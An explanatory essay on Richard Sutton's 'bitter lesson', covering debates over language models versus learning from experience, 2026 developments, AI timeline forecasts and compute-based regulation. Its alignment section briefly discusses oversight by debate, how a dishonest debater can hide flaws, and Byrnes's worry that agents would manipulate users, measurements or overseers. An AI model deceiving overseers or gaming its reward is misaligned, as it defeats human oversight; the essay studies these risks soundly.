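Silver and Sutton also wanted agents to learn from *grounded* rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions. Developers often train language models on the judgement of experts who look at an answer and decide whether it is good. Silver and Sutton compared this with judging a cake by its recipe, whereas a grounded reward could depend on whether somebody who ate the cake found it tasty. An agent that learns from the expert's judgement can't discover a recipe that the expert undervalues. People would still set the goals. If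 a user asked to get fitter, a network could turn heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward and adjust it when the user was dissatisfied.

In that paper, Silver and Sutton counted some language models as early signs of the change, including a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned from its own attempts at problems. But five months later, in the interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models use massive computation but also put in "lots of human knowledge". If systems that learn from experience eventually supersede them, he said, that will be another instance of the bitter lesson.

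Patel suggested that imitation could give a model a good prior, a reasonable first guess that experience would then improve. Sutton replied that a prior has to be a guess about something one can check. A language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but in ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether that was the right thing to say. He rejected next-token prediction as a goal because it does not change the world. He also denied that these models predict events in any meaningful sense, since an unexpected reply from a user doesn't change them.

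Patel then raised the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics was different from the physical world, which has to be learned. Working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to planning, he said, and a system doing it can have the goal of finding a proof. This was a large concession, because it means that his complaint about missing goals does not apply to a language model once developers train it against a proof checker.

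Sutton also told Patel that, in practice, starting with human knowledge and adding scalable methods later "has always turned out to be bad". KataGo and AlexNet are counterexamples, since both succeeded with human knowledge built in.

In July 2026, Sutton left Keen, the programmer John Carmack's company, to found Oak Lab. The lab aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). He had also posted a 26-word version of the lesson on X. As he recalled it for Sequoia Capital, researchers should not be distracted by human knowledge and should focus on methods that scale with computation, like search and learning. He now called language models "both a positive example and a negative example" of the lesson. They are a positive example because training on the internet lets developers scale them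 up enormously, and a negative one because the internet is finite.

He based the second half of that verdict on what he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call the *big world hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents, so every agent has to approximate and keep adjusting its approximations to the part of the world it finds itself in. Sutton said language models don't do this because their weights (the network's parameters) "never change" after release. Javed named as exceptions some models at the coding company Cursor, which updates them with data from many users at once.

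Updating a network on one example at a time usually damages what it already knows, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton thinks this can be fixed by giving each weight its own learning speed, so that most barely move when a new example arrives, and by regularly adding new units with random weights and keeping the ones that prove useful. Javed doubted that anyone could add these algorithms to an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the beginning. But he did not object to training on human data first, as long as learning continues afterwards, which is a milder position than the one Sutton took with Patel.

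Oak Lab has not yet built a system that could win the contest. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton gave a talk in July 2026 on OaK ("options and knowledge"), a design in which an agent sets its own sub-problems, learns a skill for solving each one and plans in terms of those skills. Sutton acknowledged that he can't build it yet and said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might take another 5, 10 or 20 years. Javed expects the new approach to perform worse than language models before it performs better, so poor early results would not count against it.

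Sutton told reporters at the same conference that the field's eight years of focus on human data had disappointed him, but that agents offered a way back to learning from experience. He predicted that in eight more years this approach will be as widely accepted as language models are today (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*). This timeframe is more precise than the "long run" of the 2019 essay, although the forecast is about how widely the approach will be accepted, not how well it will perform.

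### Imitation as a way to get started

Patel answered Sutton in October 2025 with *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, which argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not opposites. He says next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model is rewarded for how well it predicts the token. He also borrows Ilya Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel. The supply is limited, but no civilisation could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels.

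Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a problem's answer is ten tokens long, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, and a program rewards only the exact answer. A network that picks tokens at random will succeed about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts, so in practice it will never receive a reward to learn from. A network that has learned from human text might succeed once in 1,000 attempts, which is enough to begin. Patel points out that nobody knows how to train a model from scratch, by reward alone, to solve Olympiad problems or write whole applications.

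Rewards of this kind also provide very little information, which supports Sutton's argument. A pass or fail carries at most one bit, and it may come only after the model has written tens of thousands of tokens. If the model passes once in 1,000 attempts, each result provides about a hundredth of a bit on average. People and animals, by contrast, learn from everything they observe along the way. Patel accepts this, and agrees with Sutton that today's models need far too many examples, depend on human data that will run out and don't learn on the job. He suggests that developers might work around the last problem, for instance by letting a model decide when to train itself on what it has just seen.

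Patel's conclusion is closer to Sutton's than the tone of the interview suggested. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that follow Sutton's vision, so the two seem to disagree mostly about the order of events.

Karpathy concedes more, writing that the leading models have "a lot of humanness involved at all the stages": people wrote the initial training text, curated the examples for further training, and tuned the mixture of tasks for reinforcement learning. He agrees that no one has an algorithm that could learn solely from its own experience of the world, and asks whether one is possible.

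People who think AI can learn from scratch usually point to AlphaZero or to animals, but neither example convinces Karpathy. He argues that Go is a simple, closed world and that animals don't start from scratch. A baby zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it could not do if it began by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution supplied most of that ability in advance. AI companies can't rerun evolution, but they do have huge numbers of documents to train on, so "pretraining is our crappy evolution". Karpathy therefore considers language models "practically" in line with the bitter lesson, at least compared with what came before, and treats learning purely from scratch as an ideal that researchers may never reach.

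The zebra example is good evidence that a learner needs a rich starting point, but weaker evidence that human text provides the right one. Evolution prepared the zebra for running, whereas people have written very little about how to move a leg. Text should be a much better starting point for mathematics or programming than for the physical skills that interest Sutton.

### Is training data built-in knowledge?

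Rogers agrees with Sutton that language models depend on human knowledge, but thinks this is a problem for Sutton's essay. In the ICLR post, Rogers argues that Sutton warns researchers against building in their own knowledge but leaves a giant loophole for knowledge that enters through the training data. Text has to come from people, unlike the games that a chess or Go program plays against itself, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. Synthetic text still depends on people because the models that generate it learned from them. Rogers concludes that "scaling exacerbated rather than eliminated our dependence on handcrafted knowledge".

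Rogers also describes how developers now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and compares this with old-fashioned AI, in which programmers wrote hundreds of patterns by hand. Developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern instead. This covers the common cases, but language also has many rare ones, and nobody can tell which of those a model has missed.

Whether data counts as built-in knowledge is partly a matter of degree. Most people who wrote web pages did so for their own reasons, and no AI researcher had to understand the subject. A physicist paid by a company to write worked solutions for its next model is doing something much closer to what the builders of expert systems did. For Sutton's argument, though, the origin of the data matters less than whether the supply grows with computation. More computation lets a model generate more checked attempts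 at a problem, but it doesn't increase the supply of web pages or commissioned solutions.

One of Rogers's examples is weak. OpenAI had exclusive access to data from FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, and Rogers takes this as a sign that task-specific human knowledge is still the best strategy. But access does not show how much the data helped, and Rogers notes that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without it. The central claim is also narrower than the example, because Rogers considers dependence on people unavoidable where human knowledge is a big part of what a system has to model, as opposed to physics or abstract logic alone.

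Sutton therefore wants agents to learn from the world, while Rogers wants developers to credit and reward the people who supply good data. Rogers also has a practical objection to Sutton's plan, which is that if a company let its customer service chatbot learn on the job, customers would suffer from its mistakes.

In *Game over for pure LLMs*, Gary Marcus welcomed the interview as a sign that Sutton had come to agree with him, writing that Sutton had "gotten off the bus" and now "sounds exactly like me". Both say that language models lack a proper model of the world, but Marcus adds that they differ on the remedy. Sutton relies more on reinforcement learning, and Marcus on innate constraints and *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

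The 2019 essay was about that difference, and in the talk that 胡 describes, Sutton again told designers to let agents discover regularities for themselves. He had not changed his mind about scaling either. In 2001 he argued that an AI system can maintain only the knowledge it can check, and he later made the same complaint to Sequoia Capital about language models, whose knowledge people correct after the initial training and then freeze. Sutton is therefore a critic of language models, as Marcus said, but not a new one, as Marcus implied.

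### Checkable tasks and computation at answer time

Since 2024, developers have added two techniques to language models that look a lot like the learning and search Sutton recommends. The first is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem.
2. A program checks each attempt by comparing the final answer, running the code or verifying a formal proof.
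3. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.
4. The improved model tries again, usually on other problems.

In one common version, the adjustment depends on how far an attempt's score is above or below the average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing. So somebody has to supply problems of roughly the right difficulty and programs that check the attempts. Patel, summarising Sutton's side, calls these environments "human furnished playgrounds".

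The second technique is to use more computation when the model answers. It can reason at greater length, or make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.9% in 10,000. In practice, attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same ways, so the gains are smaller. Without a reliable check, a correct answer would also be hard to find among the wrong ones.

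Making many attempts at a proof and checking each one is search in Sutton's sense. A single long chain of reasoning fits this definition less well, because the same network that made a mistake also has to detect it. Reinforcement learning on checked attempts is learning in his sense, since it adjusts the system according to reward.

Sutton's remaining objection is that researchers have never built a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it. He told Sequoia Capital that games and mathematics work because people already know the model: the rules of Go determine the next position, and the proof language Lean determines what follows from each step. DeepMind's MuZero learned a model and planned with it in board games and Atari, but Javed narrowed the claim to models built from abstractions that the system discovered for itself. On that reading, today's language models use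 the right methods in the setting where those methods are easiest to apply.

### What happened in 2026

The participants expected different things from language models:

| Question | Sutton | Patel and Karpathy | Rogers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can reinforcement learning build on a language model? | A bad starting point, but mathematics is different | Yes, because imitation gets it started | Yes, with a lot of human engineering |
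| What will happen to human data? | It becomes a limit, and learners from experience overtake | It runs out, but it will have done its job | People will always have to supply more |
| Can a released model keep learning? | Only with new algorithms that change its weights | Memory and long contexts may go some of the way | It will need fresh human contributions |

The most dramatic results were in mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that settles the Navier-Stokes problem, the famous question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026) describes how thousands of agents worked on it for 88 hours and exchanged about 2.7 million messages. OpenAI chose the problems, divided the agents into a few groups and changed direction once. Its coding tool, Codex, passed the best ideas between groups. In November a mathematician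 working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026), betting markets had expected a proof in 2035.

These proofs show that a system that began by imitating people can go well beyond what people have written. Patel and Karpathy had predicted that reinforcement learning would work on such a foundation, and in mathematics they were right. Silver and Sutton also deserve some credit, because they had named mathematics as a field where learning from experience was already replacing human examples. The proofs are hardest to reconcile with Sutton's remark that starting from human knowledge always turns out badly, although he had set mathematics apart in the same conversation. They hardly affect Rogers's claim, because it excludes abstract logic.

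The proofs can't show whether human text was necessary. Testing this would require a second system, trained without human text, that used similar computation on the same problems. AlphaProof began with 100,000 human proofs and generated a thousand times as many, but we can't tell from this ratio how far it would have got without the human ones.

A second development, in how people build AI agents, is easier to interpret. Until recently, people who wanted an agent to do a long task built a *workflow* around the model, with prompt templates, fixed sequences of steps and rules for which information to supply when. Mollick, who teaches management, had expected that organising groups of agents would also take careful human design, much like building a company. He now says he was wrong and "fell prey to The Bitter Lesson". Newer models plan the steps, look for information and divide up the work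 themselves.

In *The Bitter Lesson Ate Your AI Factory*, the programmer Stanislav Zmiev (2026) concludes from tests of coding agents that the next model makes every workflow useless. In one test, Dan Luu had agents write a version of the compression program Zstd and gave them 26 different instructions for testing their work, plus a few popular ready-made sets. Agents with no additional instructions did well above average, and those with the popular sets did worse. In another comparison, a minimal agent program matched or beat the elaborate ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Zmiev's conclusion is too strong, because some instructions may still have helped in Luu's test, and both comparisons involve programming, where an agent can run its code to find out whether it works.

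Sutton's essay predicted this pattern, but here the general system is the language model. Language models can beat hand-built workflows and, if Sutton's forecast is right, still lose to agents that learn from experience. Rogers could add that if models now plan well partly because they practised in environments that people designed, engineers are still supplying some of the knowledge, but at an earlier stage.

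Human direction also still changes what the models do. Codex used three agents when Mollick asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, but thirteen when he sketched three teams in a few sentences. In *Human-Pilled*, Tim O'Reilly (2026) describes an AI assistant at his publishing company that agreed with a manager that an overloaded team needed another engineer. When a colleague told it to consult the company's collection of expert books, it advised against hiring and recommended finding out which repetitive work was taking up the team's time. O'Reilly thinks the model had already learned much of this material in training and needed to be pointed to it. However, he is describing his own company's product and doesn't report whether the second recommendation was better.

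Sutton's description of learning after release still fits most products. O'Reilly, who accepts the bitter lesson, recently used Anthropic's Fable model for a technical project on a Mac. It kept treating a command program that Macs don't use by default as the default, and had to work out the mistake again every time, where a person would have learned it once. But the personal agents that Mollick describes pick up a good deal about a user's circumstances from messages and accounts, without any change to their weights. One of them found that Mollick had put the wrong project number on a permit request. This is roughly what Patel and Karpathy expected from memory and context, but it is not yet the learning Sutton has in mind, in which an agent forms new concepts as it goes along.

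AI companies still pay for human expertise, by Beren Millidge's account billions of dollars a year. Labelbox, a sponsor of Sutton's interview with Patel, used the episode to advertise practice environments for AI agents, made with the help of a "massive network of subject-matter experts". Rogers and Sutton both predicted this demand. Sutton told Patel that adding human knowledge to language models makes them better and "feels good". But his argument implies that human contributions should become a smaller part of the cost of training as agents generate more of their own experience, while Rogers's implies that companies will have to keep buying them, at least for work that depends on what people know and want.

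## The lesson in AI forecasting and alignment research

Sutton wrote about how AI had progressed and how researchers should spend their time. By 2020 other people were using a similar idea to predict when very capable AI would arrive and to plan safety research. If capability comes mainly from computation and existing methods, a forecaster can estimate dates from budgets and chip prices, and a safety researcher can treat today's systems as small versions of future ones. Some of them cited Sutton, while others had the idea before his essay or got it elsewhere.

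### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. Its developers had trained it only to predict text, but it could unscramble anagrams or translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Branwen (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took this as support for the old idea named in the title. In its strong form, researchers need only one architecture that scales, such as self-attention. They can then train larger networks on more varied data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on all that data. In the weak form, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, people must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, and compute mainly helps them do so.

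Branwen also explained why predicting text might produce intelligence. Researchers can measure prediction error in bits per character. Random guessing scores 8, a network that has learned only letter frequencies scores about 5, and one that has learned words and some grammar scores about 2. People score about 0.7. Choosing "he" or "she" correctly every time improves the average by less than 0.02 bits, so the last small gains require the most understanding. A network that predicted text as well as people do would have to get causes and intentions right wherever they affect the next word.

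This argument had never convinced Branwen, because a network might need more text than exists to get that far. GPT-3 made it more plausible by staying on the curve that smaller models had followed. On that curve, a thousand times as much compute would reduce the prediction error by about 28%, but Branwen did not know what new abilities that would bring.

Branwen used "the Bitter Lesson" almost as another name for the scaling hypothesis, but credited earlier believers, including Moravec, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, with foreseeing GPT-3. Amodei worked on *AI and Compute* at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. The strong version of the scaling hypothesis goes further than Sutton, who thinks language models need new algorithms to keep learning.

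Branwen also concluded that AI researchers' reassurances about risk were worthless, because the researchers would say the same things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true.

The essay's technical forecast was more accurate than its social one, since Branwen doubted that many organisations would change their approach, let alone start an arms race. A sceptical essay from the same period, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The mathematical proofs of 2026 refute that, but they are weaker evidence for the strong hypothesis because developers had by then added reinforcement learning and search to text prediction.

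### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, turned the idea into a calculation. She says in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) that she started in about May 2019, two months after Sutton's essay appeared. But in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), she traces the project to discussions with Amodei and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time. The scaling hypothesis, Cotra's forecast and much early alignment research therefore came partly from the same small group. Their agreement owes little to Sutton, but it also doesn't count as several independent confirmations.

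Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a *transformative* model, meaning one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much compute this would take with the algorithms of 2020:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. Cotra assumed about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each, ten times her estimate for the brain. The second factor, the *effective horizon*, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. In her most likely case it is around nine hours, or 32,000 seconds. She estimated the number of data points from how the needs of existing networks grow with their size. Her median for this case implies about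 10¹⁴ of them:

10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

Because nobody knows the right horizon, or even whether the brain is the right comparison, Cotra used six estimates and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight | Affordable, by a simplified calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, with a large allowance for cruder designs | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
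| Short horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% | 2035 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2041 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of up to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2058 |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 |

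The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low.

The dates in the last column come from trends in the price of compute, spending on training and algorithmic progress. Cotra expected that in 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion, which gives 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the compute needed every two to three years. If each halving took 2.5 years, the compute needed would fall by a factor of four from 2020 to 2025, so the run would be equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The medium-horizon anchor requires about 19 million times as much, or 24 more doublings.

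The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, which adds 0.4 doublings a year. Better algorithms add another 0.4. Spending doubles every two years, which adds 0.5, until it reaches Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest economy's output in about 2042. After that it grows only with the economy, at 3% a year. The 24 doublings therefore take about 19 years, until 2044. Before spending reaches its limit, cheaper computation supplies 44% of the growth in actual compute, leaving algorithms aside. Afterwards it supplies about nine-tenths, so the forecast then depends on the falling prices in Sutton's explanation.

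Cotra's full model gives later dates, partly because it assumes a limit on how far algorithms can improve. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that the model puts the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Where the forecast assumes the lesson

This arithmetic works only if enough compute, applied with known kinds of methods, would produce a transformative model. Cotra put the chance of that at about 90% with the amount of compute in the evolution anchor, and about 80% with the amount in the long-horizon anchor or below. One of her reasons was AlphaStar, DeepMind's program that plays the video game *StarCraft*. By her estimate, training AlphaStar took less computation than all animal nervous systems perform in a second, but the program could do far more than the jellyfish-like creatures that first had neurons.

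She accepted that somebody could defend a figure of about a third instead of 80%. Epoch AI, in a guide to the model, gives the probability of transformative AI before 2050 as 47%, which would fall to roughly 20% if scaled down in proportion.

The assumption is stronger than the soft reading of Sutton's essay, because it requires known kinds of method to be enough, but weaker than the hard reading, because Cotra counted algorithmic progress separately. She also put more weight on compute than on human insight. The genome anchor would require far less compute, but Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a compact network, which she described as a step from machine learning towards ordinary programming. The lifetime anchor might require people to build in a baby's intuitive grasp of physics and psychology. She gave these two anchors a combined weight of 15%.

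A reader who commented on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) thought the framework assumed almost nothing. Someone who believes data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the compute requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with one for data. This is true, but the date would then depend on that person's judgement about data, and the trends in compute would add little. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, made a more modest case for the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he valued it for the limits it puts on plausible dates.

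### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra treated the growth of compute and the improvement of algorithms as outside trends. In his 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, let AI affect both. He credited the researcher Carl Shulman with many of the core ideas and took the compute requirement for full automation mostly from Cotra. His model works as a loop:

1. More effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by gains from better algorithms, lets AI do a larger share of economic tasks.
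2. Companies then invest more, and AI does some of the research on chips and algorithms.
3. Both make effective compute grow faster.

Davidson estimated that moving from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them requires 10,000 times as much effective compute. At the model's original growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, that would take ten years. With the loop, it would take about three. Astral Codex Ten reports that he expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

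This goes well beyond Sutton's essay, in which people still have to find ways to use the computation. If AI can do that research, computation can also produce new methods, and human ingenuity no longer limits progress separately. But the loop can't produce the first systems capable of useful research, so Davidson still needed Cotra's assumption to explain how it starts.

### How the dates look now

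In 2022, Cotra moved her own median from about 2050 to 2040. By February 2026, when Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2040 was towards the late end of the dates under discussion. He found that Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of compute. Their largest error was in expecting algorithms to become only about 30% more efficient a year. Epoch AI's estimate was 200%, a threefold improvement. Compute had also grown faster than forecast, and the two together meant that effective compute was growing 10.7-fold a year.

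If algorithms improve threefold a year from 2020, the simplified calculation gives a date of about 2032 instead of 2044, with the requirement still at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and the 2025 training run at 4 × 10²⁶. Using the full 10.7-fold growth from 2025 gives 2030. Alexander reports that John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025, also got 2030, compared with the original model's median of 2043.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. She started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, then assumed slower progress because a transformative task would be harder to optimise for directly. Alexander blames the choice of AlexNet, which was an easy target. But if part of the threefold rate comes from larger models, multiplying it by the growth in compute counts that gain twice.

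The choice of horizon matters less than it once seemed to. Alexander cites measurements from early 2026 by the evaluation group METR, in which AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours and were approaching tasks that take a day. He also cites a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI needs a horizon of weeks to months before it can seriously speed up its own development. Raising the horizon from nine hours to a month multiplies the compute requirement by about 80, which adds less than two years if compute grows 10.7-fold a year.

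Other critics had noticed how much the model's forecast depended on a few inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist called the model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue, and added that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra used single values for key rates instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, so it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median date in the current discussion.

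The corrected date of 2030 is still a forecast, and nobody has yet trained a model that meets Cotra's definition. Her expectation that progress would follow measurable trends has held up so far. Her least accurate input was the rate at which people find better methods, which the bitter lesson does not predict.

### A better paradigm, or a missing algorithm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that a brain and a computer use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. Nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts just because the brain runs on about 20 watts. He expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the old computing requirement irrelevant. Astral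 Codex Ten notes that he thought AI would come sooner than Cotra did, and had half-seriously offered even odds on 2030.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed. If someone finds a method that needs less compute, AI arrives before brute force would have been enough. This is a fair defence of the model as an upper limit, but a weaker one of the 2052 median, which many people read as a prediction.

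The record of such forecasts is mixed. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, and later changed the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. Yudkowsky can point to a spread of thirty years among people using the same kind of argument. But Kurzweil and Legg's date no longer looks foolish, so Yudkowsky's "never works" may turn out to be too strong.

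Alexander judged that no paradigm shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had happened by February 2026. The nearest thing was the use of more computation at answer time, from about 2024. Yudkowsky was probably right that 2050 was too late, but because existing methods improved quickly rather than because of a paradigm shift.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) that if researchers work out how the brain learns, the relevant estimate of the computing needed is what one brain computes while growing up. Cotra put this at 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times what AlphaStar used. On this view, computers have been powerful enough for years, and researchers still lack the learning algorithm. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes predicted that language models would not scale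 to superintelligence, and that a new approach could get there quickly with little extra research and modest hardware.

Cotra's reply to forecasts of this kind was that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained a transformative model already, or at least be making a lot of money from a partial one. That neither has happened is good evidence against a method that needs so little compute and that people already know how to use, but weak evidence against one that nobody has discovered. The proofs of 2026 are some evidence against Byrnes's view, because they show language models doing original work that many people thought would require a different kind of system.

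Byrnes's view is compatible with much of Sutton's. The algorithm Byrnes envisions would learn from experience, as Sutton wants, and would not need experts to write down what it should know. If such an algorithm exists, Sutton's advice was right, but compute is a poor guide to when advanced AI will arrive.

### Safety research on learned systems

*Alignment* research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. More than two years before Sutton's essay, Christiano argued in *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016) that people might build AGI by scaling up known techniques, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He recommended studying how to align such "prosaic" systems because researchers knew roughly what they would look like and could begin immediately, and because there would be little time to prepare if they came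 soon.

Sutton's essay supports part of this reasoning. The builders of an expert system could read its rules, but training sets a language model's billions of parameters, and nobody can tell what the model will do just by reading them. If learned systems keep outperforming hand-built ones, safety researchers will have to work with opaque systems.

This conclusion could hold even if current methods are not sufficient. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI, but one that would also be learned and hard to inspect. The stronger assumption, that current methods are sufficient, matters when researchers expect experimental results from today's language models to hold for later systems. If Byrnes is right, much of that work may not transfer.

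Branwen also argues, in an appendix to the essay, that a model might learn to pursue goals even if text about people pursuing them were removed from its training data, which is an apparently simple safety method. The idea of a goal is useful even for predicting things that have none. Treating a river as if it wanted to reach the lowest point, for example, is easier than tracking every current. A large enough model might therefore acquire goal-directed reasoning from physics alone. The argument is speculative, and Branwen accepts that nobody knows how much data or variety this would take.

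### Oversight that grows with compute

Other researchers apply the lesson to safety methods. Jesse Hoogland, who leads the research organisation Timaeus, cites Sutton in *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) and argues that safety methods should improve with more compute. A hand-written list of forbidden requests does not improve this way, because someone has to foresee each case, as the builders of expert systems had to.

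One of his examples is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, before Sutton's essay. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge who could not check the whole argument alone. If a proof has 1,024 steps and one is wrong, the debater attacking the proof says which half contains the error, then which quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has only one step to check. More computation lets the debaters handle longer arguments while the judge's work stays the same.

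This works only if the critic can find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw, even when the honest side knew there must be one. Extra rounds of debate do not help in that case.

*Interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a network, can also make use of more computation. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write an explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and scored how well each explanation predicted the neuron's activity. Using GPT-4 let them cover every neuron, which no human team would have done, but most of the explanations scored poorly.

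People who object to applying the lesson to alignment often start by distinguishing abilities from values. A chess program that misjudges positions loses games, and learning corrects the error. The world doesn't correct a wrong goal in this way, and a more capable system only gets better at pursuing it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that abilities would therefore generalise to new situations further than alignment would.

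Using more compute for oversight helps only if it adds information that the first check lacked. In an example with invented numbers, a model produces a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, and an automatic checker approves every good answer but also 1% of the bad ones. Only about 9% of the approved answers are good. Making more attempts produces an approved answer sooner, but the share that are good stays at 9%. A second checker with the same error rate raises that share to 91% if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but leaves it at 9% if both approve the same bad answers.

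In mathematics, a proof checker provides that information. Nothing comparable exists for many human values, which is why Byrnes objected in 2025 to Silver and Sutton's proposal to base rewards on measurements and user feedback. He agreed that powerful AI would probably learn from experience, but thought such an agent would have reason to manipulate the user or the measurements once it could. He considers designing the reward an unsolved technical problem.

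Language models have learned a great deal from ordinary text about what people value, without anyone writing out the rules. Defenders of scaling can point to this as a success for learning over hand-coding. But a model can predict what people would approve of without being motivated by it, and a system that understands its overseers well is also better able to deceive them.

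## The lesson in AI regulation based on computing power

Governments have also used the link between computation and capability to decide which AI models to regulate. They reason that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that compute is easier to observe and restrict than data, algorithms or people. A law that applies only to the largest training runs should therefore cover the models most likely to be dangerous and leave most developers alone. Sutton's essay supports the claim that more compute tends to produce more capable models, but it has no bearing on how easily governments can observe or restrict compute.

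### Why compute is easier to regulate

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the case in detail. For the first step they cite Sutton's essay, and they describe scaling laws as a way of quantifying it. For the second, they name four properties of compute:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling, and the buildings that house such clusters are hard to hide.
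- It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.
- It is quantifiable. Regulators can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, but they have no good measure of a researcher's talent.
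- Few firms make it. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for the design of data-centre graphics processors.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none of them. They acknowledge that studying deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases them towards finding compute important.

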